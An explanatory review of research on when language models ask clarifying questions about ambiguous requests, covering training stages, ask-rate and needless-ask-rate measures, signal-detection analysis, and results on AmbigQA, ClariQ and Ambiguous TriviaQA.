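# How often language models ask clarifying questions, before and after preference tuning

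## What is measured when a model does or does not ask

Language models regularly receive requests that have more than one plausible meaning. An example is "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?", which *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) took from real Google searches. Two American football players have had that name, and the answer is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III. A model can give one player's total, give both totals with the names attached, or ask the user which Clay Matthews they mean.

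A request is ambiguous if it has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. An underspecified request leaves out a detail the model needs to do what the user wants, such as the date of a flight. It also counts as ambiguous, since each possible date is a different reading. A clarifying question asks the user which reading they meant or asks for the missing detail.

Giving both totals works well for Clay Matthews because two people have that name and each answer is a number. Giving every answer works less well when a question has more readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which trains models to list readings with their answers, limits the list to five pairs and suggests that clarifying questions may be better beyond that. In practice, models mostly pick one reading and answer it, and researchers disagree about why. Many suspect the cause is the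 last part of training, in which people's preferences between responses shape the model's behaviour.

### The training stages

Every chat model starts as a base model, which developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next. This training doesn't make it an assistant, so a base model given a question may continue with an answer, a similar question, or the rest of an imagined forum thread.

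In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to produce similar responses. A model trained this way to follow instructions is called instruction-tuned. If the examples almost never contain a clarifying question, the model is unlikely to ask one.

Preference tuning uses comparisons instead of examples. An annotator sees two or more responses to the same request and marks which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the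 reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this procedure to supervised learning. Both methods start from the same kind of judgement, so if annotators mark clarifying questions down, either can pass that preference on to the model.

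Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a researcher can give the same requests to the base model, the SFT model and the preference-tuned model and see where the asking drops off. Two conjectures predict different results. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, speculated that models seldom ask because their pre-training or fine-tuning data contain few dialogues with clarifying questions. If the shortage is in the pre-training text, the base model should already ask rarely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculated that the cause is preference labeling. Annotators usually judge only the next response, so a complete answer that assumes one interpretation of the request looks better than a question that only helps a turn later. If so, the drop should come between SFT and preference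 tuning.

Comparing how often a model asks questions before and after preference tuning is difficult. A base model needs text around the request to make it respond as if in a conversation, and the choice of that text can raise or lower the number of questions it asks. Commercial developers also tend to release only the finished model.

### Three different measurements

A researcher can test a model with the Clay Matthews question in three ways. She can send the question on its own and see whether the model asks anything. This tests spontaneous asking, meaning asking when the prompt doesn't mention ambiguity or questions, and it is the closest of the available tests to what a user would see. She can also ask the model to label the question as ambiguous or clear, which is an identification task. Finally, she can tell the model that the question is ambiguous, instruct it to write a clarifying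 question, and grade what it writes.

Papers on "clarification ability" report all of these, sometimes in the same table, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Part of a model's success at labelling ambiguity or writing a clarifying question comes from the instruction to do so, which draws attention to the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave the same questions to the same models with and without a request for a label. The models often recognised ambiguity when asked for a label but did not raise it when simply answering. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier separated the steps in a similar way. To test identification, they showed the model a few labelled questions and measured the probability it gave to the word "True" after "This question is ambiguous". To get a clarifying question, they added a sentence saying that one would follow.

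In an identification task, a model that calls every request ambiguous will identify all the ambiguous ones, so its score on clear requests matters as much. The wording of the question matters too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a given tool was a wise choice, then repeated the test with the question reversed so that "No" meant "use it". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to use the tool was mostly a bias toward answering "No". A yes-or-no test of ambiguity could have the same problem.

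The least settled measurement is the quality of the questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) treats detecting ambiguity, writing the question and answering after the user's reply as separate tasks, each with its own score. In programming, *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports how often a model asks about a faulty specification and, separately, how often the question is a good one. Some requests are too vague for the question to be graded. For example, a model asked "Who won?" can hardly reply with more than "Who won what?" *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) leaves such requests out of its quality scores because every reference question for them is just a general request for more detail.

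Even when a model asks spontaneously, researchers need a rule for what counts as a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues check whether the response begins with "Clarifying Question:", which is reliable for models they had trained to write that label but would miss nearly every question from an ordinary chat model. Counting question marks would include too much, since "Would you like to know more about his career?" doesn't help establish which man the user meant. Su and Cardie used another language model to mark whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A response could receive more than one mark, so a model that gives Clay Matthews III's total and then asks whether the user meant his father counts as both answering and asking. Counting only responses that ask without answering would give a lower figure for the same model.

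### Ask rate and needless-ask rate

The ask rate is the share of ambiguous requests to which a model responds with a clarifying question. The needless-ask rate is the share of clear requests to which it does the same. Assessing a model's judgement requires both rates, because a program that replies "What do you mean?" to every request scores 100% on both.

Three hypothetical models each receive 100 ambiguous and 100 clear requests. Each model should ask about the ambiguous requests and answer the clear ones.

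| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks on ambiguous requests (ask rate) | 5 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Asks on clear requests (needless-ask rate) | 1 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 104 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Share of its questions that had a reason | 5 of 6 | 60 of 115 | 60 of 70 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.99 | −0.19 | 0.51 |

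When a request is unclear, B and C ask equally often, and A asks far less. But B asks almost as often when the request is clear, so whether it asks is close to random. A and B make the right decision about equally often, though A hardly ever asks and B asks more than half the time. C is the only one of the three that a user would want to use.

The bottom two rows come from signal-detection theory, a method from psychology that Dong and colleagues apply to language models. Call the ask rate H, for hits, and the needless-ask rate F, for false alarms. Then

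d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the model's behaviour separates ambiguous requests from clear ones. The criterion, c, is how much it takes to make the model ask, with positive values for a reluctant model. A comes out somewhat more sensitive than B and much more reluctant. That should be taken lightly, because A asked only six questions in all, and two more needless ones would cut its d′ from 0.68 to 0.24. Any study of models that almost never ask runs into this problem.

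Real models can behave like A and B. On When2Call, a benchmark on when to use a tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), although gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Something similar happens with clarifying questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, compares several methods on a set of vague and fully specified instructions. Methods with similar ask rates differ substantially in how often they correctly judge whether to ask.

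If a model asks less after preference tuning, it may have become worse at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones (lower sensitivity), or it may tell them apart as well as before but be more reluctant to ask (a stricter criterion). The ask rate alone does not show which change occurred. In four models from three developers, Dong and colleagues used training to shift the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. They studied decisions about using tools and designed the training method for this purpose, so their result is evidence only that such a shift is possible. They also warn that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples and should not be compared across benchmarks.

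Some researchers combine correct answers and needless questions into a single score. Kuhn and colleagues multiply the credit for a correct answer by 0.8 if the model first asked a question about a clear request. They say the value is arbitrary, and it has to be, because the right penalty depends on how much a needless question annoys the user and how common ambiguous requests are. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were ambiguous instead of 500, model C would ask 60 useful questions and 90 needless ones, so most of its questions would waste the user's time.

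Models can also ask poor questions when a request is ambiguous. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations with a simulated user, a program built on a language model. The program is given the intended meaning and reveals it only when the tested model asks about it or gets it wrong. When GPT-5.4 was told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity in a request for a database query, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.89 to 0.34 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.03 to 0.99, a weighted count of irrelevant questions rose from zero to 1.64, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. A needless-ask rate would not capture any of these changes, because every request in the set was ambiguous.

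Both rates require someone to have already sorted the requests into ambiguous and clear. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out that nobody has done this for open conversation. It instead uses games in which a listener must pick the object that a speaker describes from a fixed set. If the description fits two objects, the listener clearly should ask a question.

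Another way round is to take recorded conversations and compare the model with a person turn by turn. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of turns on which the model and the person agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall rate of asking but placed its questions at random. If the person asks on 10 of 100 turns, a model that never asks agrees with the person on 90, but chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. A second model asks on 10 turns, five of which are turns where the person asked. It also agrees on 90 turns, but chance agreement is now 82%, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Using kappa this way makes the person's behaviour the standard, although the person may have skipped a question that would have helped.

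### How researchers built AmbigQA and ClariQ

Much of the evidence on clarifying questions rests on two collections from 2020. Min and colleagues built one of them, AmbigQA, from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and that have answers in Wikipedia. (AmbigQA is strictly the task and AmbigNQ the dataset, but later papers use AmbigQA for both.) Paid workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer with as few changes as possible, so that "Clay Matthews" became "Clay Matthews Jr." in one version and "Clay Matthews III" in the other. For the development and test sets, two workers did this independently and a third checked and merged their work, while each training question had one worker and no check.

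More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. The workers often missed readings: two workers on the same question agreed with an F1 score of only 60.8, where 100 would mean identical lists of answers. After the checking stage, workers and the paper's authors agreed with a score of 89.0 on a sample of 50.

The collection is useful for measuring whether models ask clarifying questions. Its questions come from people who wanted to know something, nobody made them ambiguous on purpose, and it includes both ambiguous and clear ones. Each rewrite provides a clear version of an ambiguous question for comparison and gives a simulated user a definite meaning. Dutta and colleagues used the rewrites to turn 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 test conversations.

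The labels need careful interpretation, though. Much of the ambiguity appears only after a search, so a model may fail to ask because it doesn't know there is a second Clay Matthews, rather than because it habitually presumes which one the user means. Some questions that count as ambiguous have one reading that nearly everyone would intend. Arabzadeh, Seifikar and Clarke (2022), in *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency*, give the example of who plays the White Queen in *Alice Through the Looking Glass*, where one actress plays her young and another plays her as an adult. Naming both would satisfy most people. The workers could also skip questions that were ill-formed or too ambiguous, so the collection probably has too few of the requests that most clearly call for a clarifying question.

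ClariQ comes from research on search engines. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues released it in *ConvAI3* (2020) for a competition with two tasks, deciding when to ask and deciding what to ask. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021) describes in more detail how they made it. Expert annotators took about 300 search topics used in an annual evaluation of web search between 2009 and 2014 and turned the keywords into conversational requests. Two annotators then scored each request from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (highly ambiguous). "What is average charitable donation?" received a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.78, which is high for a judgement of this sort, and a third settled their disagreements.

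For each request, two crowd workers looked through the first three pages of search results, noted the different things a person might want, and wrote six clarifying questions each. Experts removed bad and duplicate questions and had new ones written for subtopics that no question covered. The final set had 3,304 questions. Other workers wrote the answers as if they wanted one particular subtopic.

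Unlike AmbigQA, ClariQ includes human judgements of whether a request needs clarification and a stock of questions that people wrote, but it has no short correct answers. Competitors chose a question from the stock, and the organisers added it and its answer to the request and checked whether a search engine then found better documents. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that, of the steps they wanted to test, they could use ClariQ only to test detecting ambiguity. For this they counted scores of 1 and 2 as clear and 3 and 4 as ambiguous, as Arabzadeh and colleagues also did. "What is von Willebrand Disease?" has a score of 3 and so counts as ambiguous, yet a chat model can answer it with a few paragraphs on causes, symptoms and treatment. Many ClariQ requests are more broad than ambiguous in this way, and a model that answers them directly has not obviously done anything wrong.

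Neither group set out to record whether a general chat model asks unprompted. Min and colleagues avoided clarifying questions because they wanted to give the user a complete answer at once. The ClariQ organisers came closer in the competition's second stage, where systems talked to real people and had to decide at each step whether to answer or ask, but teams had entered those systems in a contest about asking. To get an ask rate from either collection, a researcher has to send the bare request to a model, decide which responses count as asking, and do the same with the clear requests.

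## AmbigQA: ten tuned models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

Su and Cardie calculated both rates on AmbigQA. They drew 1,000 questions at random, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and gave them to ten tuned chat models: six GPT, two Claude and two Qwen2.5. Each model answered every question twice, once without sources and once with Wikipedia passages returned by a search. In a separate task, the models labelled the same questions as ambiguous or clear.

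GPT-5 nano was the judge, marking what each response contained. It counted a clarifying question even when the response also gave a full answer, so the rule was generous.

### How often the models asked

The models nearly always answered. When given no passages, seven of the ten gave an answer in more than 95% of their responses to ambiguous questions, and the lowest figure was 85.7%, for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 28 of 575 questions (4.9%), while GPT-4.1 did so on two.

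| Model | Ask rate | Needless-ask rate | Ask rate with passages | Needless-ask rate with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
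| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.9% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Haiku asked most often, but ambiguity didn't prompt it to ask. It also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and 5.3% of the 2,460 rewrites in which AmbigQA's workers had removed the ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B shows the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, asked for clarification on roughly 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one. The six GPT models also asked rarely and almost only about ambiguous questions, with about 16 requests in 3,450 responses to ambiguous questions and one in 2,550 responses to clear ones.

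The judge's marks are not fully consistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, it found an answer in 99.5% of responses, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. It marked only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else, though under its instructions that figure should have been at least 99.2%. If all the responses missing from that figure had contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1's ask rate would be about 8%. That seems unlikely, because a similar gap appears on the clear questions and on the rewrites, where there is much less to ask about. But Su and Cardie report no human check of the marks, so differences of a few tenths of a point between models mean very little.

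Giving the models passages lowered the ask rate in eight of the ten and raised it in none. Su and Cardie suggest that once a model has supporting text, it treats the question as settled. That fits Sonnet, whose questions about ambiguous requests fell from about 13 to two, and which had asked almost no needless ones without passages. For Haiku the change was partly an improvement, because its needless questions fell from 23 to two while its questions about ambiguous requests fell from 28 to 14. Qwen2.5-14B followed a similar pattern, with questions about ambiguous requests falling from 11 to six and needless ones from 12 to one.

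One possible explanation is that these two models sometimes asked because they lacked the answer. The passages raised Haiku's accuracy on clear questions from 46% to 66% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 34% to 62%, which would remove much of that cause. This can't be the full explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B had the least knowledge of the ten models and asked no needless questions.

### Whether the prompt discouraged asking

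The appendix to *Knowing but Not Showing* includes the prompts for the judge, for the identification task and for sorting ambiguity into types, but not the prompt for answering questions. The text describes that task as asking the model to answer the question "directly". If the prompt contained that word, or asked for a short answer, it would have discouraged clarifying questions, and the ask rates would understate how often the models ask spontaneously. The appendix also has an unexplained table of results with a setting called "refuse_if_ambiguous". That table lists Claude 4.5 models where the rest of the paper lists Claude 3.5, so there is some doubt about which Claude versions had the highest ask rates.

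Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, avoided the problem by sending each question with no other text. They tested six tuned models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions: three from the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families, two from Qwen3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models asked a clarifying question or declined to answer on only 3% of questions. Even if all of those responses were clarifying questions about ambiguous requests, the ask rate on ambiguous requests would be below 6%. So models rarely ask on AmbigQA even when no instruction discourages it, and the missing prompt probably doesn't explain Su and Cardie's low figures.

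Neither study reports how often a model released in 2026 asks clarifying questions unprompted. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on AmbigQA, but the aim was to find out which answers the models could produce, and the prompts for collecting answers included an instruction not to ask clarifying questions.

### What the direct answers contained

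A reply can deal with ambiguity without asking a question. If a model says that Clay Matthews III had 91.5 sacks, a user who meant his father can see the mistake, but not if the model just says "91.5". Su and Cardie's judge would mark both replies as answers.

Baan and colleagues read the responses of two of the smaller models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B, to 33 ambiguous questions. More than 94% were direct answers. In 45–54% of responses, the model at least partly stated which reading it had chosen, for example by opening with "In the US". In 24–30%, it gave several answers. Only 15–20%, or five to seven of the 33 questions, got a single answer with no sign that another was possible. The sample is small, but it suggests that models leave users unaware of their assumptions less often than an ask rate near zero implies.

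Baan and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for a concise answer or a single sentence. The responses became up to ten times shorter with little effect on accuracy, but often no longer mentioned which reading of the question the model had chosen. Asked when *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows – Part 1* came out, OLMo 2 13B normally gave the date and said that it was for the United States, but when limited to one sentence, it gave only the date.

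### How much the models know

Su and Cardie argue that the models recognise ambiguity but fail to act on it. They cite the identification task, where most models labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. The same models did badly on the clear questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Clear questions labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages |
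|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 60% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 51% | 58% |
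| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52% | 56% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns. A model that guesses at random scores 50%, as does one that calls every question ambiguous. Without passages, the ten models score from 51% to 62%, so the best are modestly better than chance and several are barely better. GPT-4o caught 80% of the ambiguous questions largely because it called most questions ambiguous, including 62% of the clear ones. It also called 65% of the rewrites ambiguous.

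GPT-4 seems to be the exception. It got 94% of clear questions right but only 15% of ambiguous ones (91% and 27% with passages). It is about as good as GPT-4o at telling the two apart, with a signal-detection sensitivity of 0.53 against 0.55. But GPT-4's criterion is 1.30, meaning it tends to call questions clear, while GPT-4o's is −0.58, meaning it tends to call them ambiguous. Results on the ambiguous questions alone would therefore make GPT-4o look far better than GPT-4 at recognizing ambiguity.

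Some of the ten models therefore detect ambiguity without acting on it, while others barely detect it. GPT-4.1 was 24 percentage points more likely to call a question ambiguous when it was ambiguous than when it was clear, but only 0.3 points more likely to ask for clarification, so it clearly has information that it doesn't use when answering. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference in labelling was only 1.5 points. If it asked for clarification whenever it would have called a question ambiguous, it would do so on 68% of clear requests.

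When given passages, the models got slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones but asked for clarification even less often, which makes the gap harder to explain as ignorance. Balanced accuracy rose in nine of the ten models, by about four points on average across all ten. Su and Cardie, however, say the passages helped little with labelling, and accuracy on ambiguous questions did fall in six of the models.

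Baan and colleagues told their models that they could answer, ask for clarification or decline, and explained when each was appropriate, but the smaller models chose poorly. Of the questions that OLMo 2 7B chose to ask about, 53.5% were ambiguous. The paper gives the share in the whole set as 58.5%, though its own breakdown implies something nearer 55%. On either figure, the model did no better than random selection, so permission to ask was evidently not enough for it to recognize when it should. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, with 76.7% of the questions it chose to ask about being ambiguous.

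### Why AmbigQA makes ambiguity hard to spot

Some of the models' apparent mistakes come from errors in AmbigQA's labels. Tang and colleagues checked questions by hand and found some that look ambiguous only because a worker changed what they asked. For example, workers split "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" into one question about the date and another about the place. Another question asks who has the most likes on Instagram, and workers rewrote it separately for 2015, 2016 and 2017. A model that correctly called either question clear would be marked wrong. Tang and colleagues don't say how common such errors are. Baan and colleagues dropped 170 of the 2,002 development questions because one annotator had labeled them ambiguous and another had labeled them clear. These errors prevent a perfect score and probably lower the balanced accuracies, though nobody has measured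 by how much.

Tang and colleagues argue that a model should simply answer if it has information about only one Clay Matthews. In Su and Cardie's sample, GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for only 21% of the ambiguous questions, so it often lacked at least one of the answers.

Even when a model can give both answers to an ambiguous question, it may miss one of them. Using 100 questions with corrected labels, Tang and colleagues first tested which answers GPT-5.5 could give reliably when the question was specific. They then showed it the original question and asked for every plausible answer. On average, it listed 69% of the answers it could reliably give. A model that isn't asked to look for alternatives would presumably identify fewer.

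Models can also make the opposite mistake and invent a second reading. In one experiment, Baan and colleagues showed a model ten of its own answers to a question and let it decide what to do based on them. When the answers disagreed because the model was guessing, it sometimes made up an ambiguity to explain the disagreement, such as film adaptations that don't exist. Something similar may explain why the ten models called many clear questions ambiguous, since a model unsure of an answer could mistake its own uncertainty for ambiguity in the question.

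The kind of ambiguity also matters. Su and Cardie took the questions that the models had correctly called ambiguous and had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations by type of ambiguity. The models cited two people or things with the same name more often than human annotators did, and cited unclear scope less often. An example of unclear scope is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. In logic problems, where the needed information is either given or missing, Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* found that models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, although they underestimated how much was missing.

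Labels and answers depend on what a model writes. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the internal activations of three tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families as they read AmbigQA questions. A simple classifier trained on those activations told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91–95% accuracy, far above anything in the table. If that accuracy measures what the models can recognize, they recognize much more ambiguity than they report, even when asked.

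A classifier could score well in this experiment by detecting detail or length rather than ambiguity, because the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with extra detail, such as "NBA" before "All-Star game". The researchers also trained a reduced classifier on only one to three of each model's neurons (single values among its activations). It labelled at least 89% of 1,000 questions from a trivia collection as clear, but trivia questions also tend to be long and detailed, so the classifier may still have been detecting those features.

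The researchers then altered the models' activations. Changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B made it ask for clarification or decline to answer on 52% of the ambiguous questions it had previously answered. In the other two models, changing a single neuron did so on 18% and 13%. The researchers did not test clear questions, so the change may make a model more likely to ask or decline on any question.

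### The explanation by reward

Su and Cardie attribute the gap to reward, arguing that a model learns not to signal ambiguity it detects when doing so doesn't score well. This explanation is close to the conjecture about preference labelling, but the study doesn't test it. Su and Cardie did not run a base or SFT version of any of the ten models, released between 2023 and 2025. A shortage of clarifying questions in the pre-training text or the SFT examples would produce the same results.

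The gap between labelling and asking could also appear in a model that was never trained with a reward. The prompt for the identification task includes a definition of ambiguity, descriptions of several forms of it and an instruction to list the possible interpretations. A simple request for an answer includes none of this, so a base model might well show the same gap. The OLMo models would suit a test of this because their developer publishes versions from each stage of training, but Baan and colleagues tested only the final ones.

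## ClariQ and Ambiguous TriviaQA: GPT-3 with and without fine-tuning

In 2022, Kuhn and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT: davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a later model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Text-davinci-002 could detect ambiguity but didn't ask about it. Four years later, Su and Cardie found the same problem in some newer models.

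### Trivia questions with a missing name

The test used 200 pairs of questions made from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Each pair has a clear question and an ambiguous version of it. The ambiguous version either replaces a name with a pronoun or makes a phrase more general, and one piece of information is always enough to restore the original. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?", and a question about Europe's largest silk producer became one about Europe's largest producer.

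Kuhn and colleagues preferred these questions to AmbigQA's because these require less factual knowledge. A model can't work out who "she" is from factual knowledge, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a failure to ask. But people seldom open a conversation with a question like this.

The simulated user had the clear version of each question in its prompt, so it could reply, for example, that "she" was Judi Dench. In a hand check of 100 conversations about ambiguous questions, text-davinci-002 wrote a suitable clarifying question in 84, and the simulated user answered 83 of those correctly.

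### Four ways to prompt the model

The default prompt was only "This is a conversation between a user and a question-answering bot." A second prompt added that the bot asks for clarification if the question is ambiguous or imprecise. In the third condition, the researchers forced a question every time by adding "I have to ask the following clarifying question" after the user's request, and the model then wrote the question.

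The fourth condition was their own method, CLAM, which makes the model ask a question only when it labels the request as ambiguous. The model sees five labelled examples, then labels the request. If it gives "True" a log probability above −0.3 (a probability of about 74%), it must write a clarifying question, the simulated user replies, and the model answers using the whole conversation. Otherwise, it answers directly. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on separate questions.

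Adjusted accuracy applies the 0.8 multiplier to correct answers that follow a needless clarifying question. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly but first asks for clarification on two of those six, though both were clear. Its accuracy is 60%, but its adjusted accuracy is (4 + 2 × 0.8) / 10, or 56%.

The results for text-davinci-002 were:

| Condition | Ask rate | Needless-ask rate | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
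|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0% | 0% | 34.25% | 34.25% |
| Prompt inviting questions | 10% | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Forced questions | 100% | 100% | 53.5% | 48.25% |
| CLAM | 91% | 10% | 54.75% | 54.4% |

The model never asked a clarifying question in the first row, the only one that measures spontaneous asking. The phrase "question-answering bot" may have contributed, since it describes a program that answers. Even when the prompt described a bot that asks about ambiguous questions, the model asked about only one in ten of them. The CLAM row shows that it could distinguish most ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, so it was not using this ability to determine when to ask.

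The adjusted score is lenient because it does not penalize a needless question followed by a wrong answer, which scores zero anyway. The paper's scores for other penalties imply that CLAM eventually answered only seven of the roughly 20 clear questions correctly after asking for clarification. The penalty therefore applied to seven questions and lowered its score by just 0.35 points.

The score also depends on the share of ambiguous questions, which is half here. In the hand check, direct answers were correct for 17% of ambiguous questions and 64% of clear ones. After a clarifying exchange, answers were correct for 59% of ambiguous questions and 62% of clear ones. With those figures and the 0.8 penalty, always asking scores higher than never asking only if more than about a quarter of the questions are ambiguous.

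### Detecting ambiguity in ClariQ

CLAM's detection rate is far higher than that of any of the ten chat models on AmbigQA, but ambiguity is much easier to label in Ambiguous TriviaQA. Most of its ambiguous questions contain a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and the labelled examples in the prompt included similar phrases, such as "this ocean". Few of the search requests in ClariQ, which annotators scored from 1 to 4 for how much they needed clarification, contain such obvious clues.

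Kuhn and colleagues used ClariQ only to test whether the model could identify ambiguous requests, so the results don't measure how often it asks clarifying questions unprompted. They counted requests scored 1 or 2 as clear and those scored 3 or 4 as ambiguous. The model saw seven labelled requests, and they again measured the probability of "True". The labels are hard to predict. The prompt gives "What is Fickle Creek Farm" as an example of a clear request, but the similar question about von Willebrand Disease counts as ambiguous.

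Results from older methods indicate how hard the task is. Arabzadeh and colleagues split the scores the same way and trained three smaller language models, BERT, BART and RoBERTa, to predict the label. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method scores a random ambiguous request as more ambiguous than a random clear one. The trained models reached 0.66 to 0.74. The researchers' own method, which checks whether the passages a search returns fit together, reached 0.79. On the trivia questions, text-davinci-002 scored 0.93. ClariQ's test set has only 62 labelled requests, so small differences between methods mean little.

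In *Zero-Shot and Efficient Clarification Need Prediction in Conversational Search*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked five tuned models to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether each ClariQ request was vague. They counted every request with a score other than 1 as ambiguous, which made 262 of the 299 labelled requests ambiguous and 37 clear. Their main measure, weighted F1, averages the scores for the two classes in proportion to their size. Because so few requests were clear, a program that always answers "yes" would score 81.8, higher than any of the models.

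The published precision, recall and F1 scores, together with the class sizes, are enough to work out how many requests each model labelled correctly:

| Model | Ambiguous requests labelled correctly (of 262) | Clear requests labelled correctly (of 37) | Balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 37 | 51% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 35 | 58% | 32.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 150 | 18 | 53% | 63.7 |
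| GPT-4o mini | 140 | 30 | 67% | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 187 | 12 | 52% | 71.5 |
| Always "yes" | 262 | 0 | 50% | 81.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest F1 of the five mainly because it answered "yes" most often, and it was barely better than chance at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. GPT-4 tended not to label requests as ambiguous, as on AmbigQA. With two labelled examples in the prompt, it correctly labelled 117 ambiguous requests, up from 54, while the number of clear requests it labelled correctly fell only from 35 to 33. GPT-4 could evidently recognise more of the ambiguity than its first answers suggested.

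Lu and colleagues' method has the same problem. A language model writes 5,000 ambiguous and specific requests, and a small BERT model learns from them. The best version scored 87.0 on ClariQ but recognised only 11 of the 37 clear requests. Its balanced accuracy was about 63%, lower than GPT-4o mini's with no examples.

Other work with language models on ClariQ assumes that a question is needed. *AGENT-CQ* (2024) prompts models to write varied clarifying questions for the requests, then has models simulate the users' replies. None of these evaluations gives chat models only the requests and counts how often they ask a clarifying question.

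### What the base model could do

An appendix to the paper by Kuhn and colleagues repeats the experiments with davinci, a base model. Davinci also distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, though less reliably than text-davinci-002, and its accuracy on ambiguous questions also rose when the prompt forced it to ask for clarification. But the appendix doesn't report how often davinci asked under the default prompt, so the base and tuned models' ask rates can't be compared.

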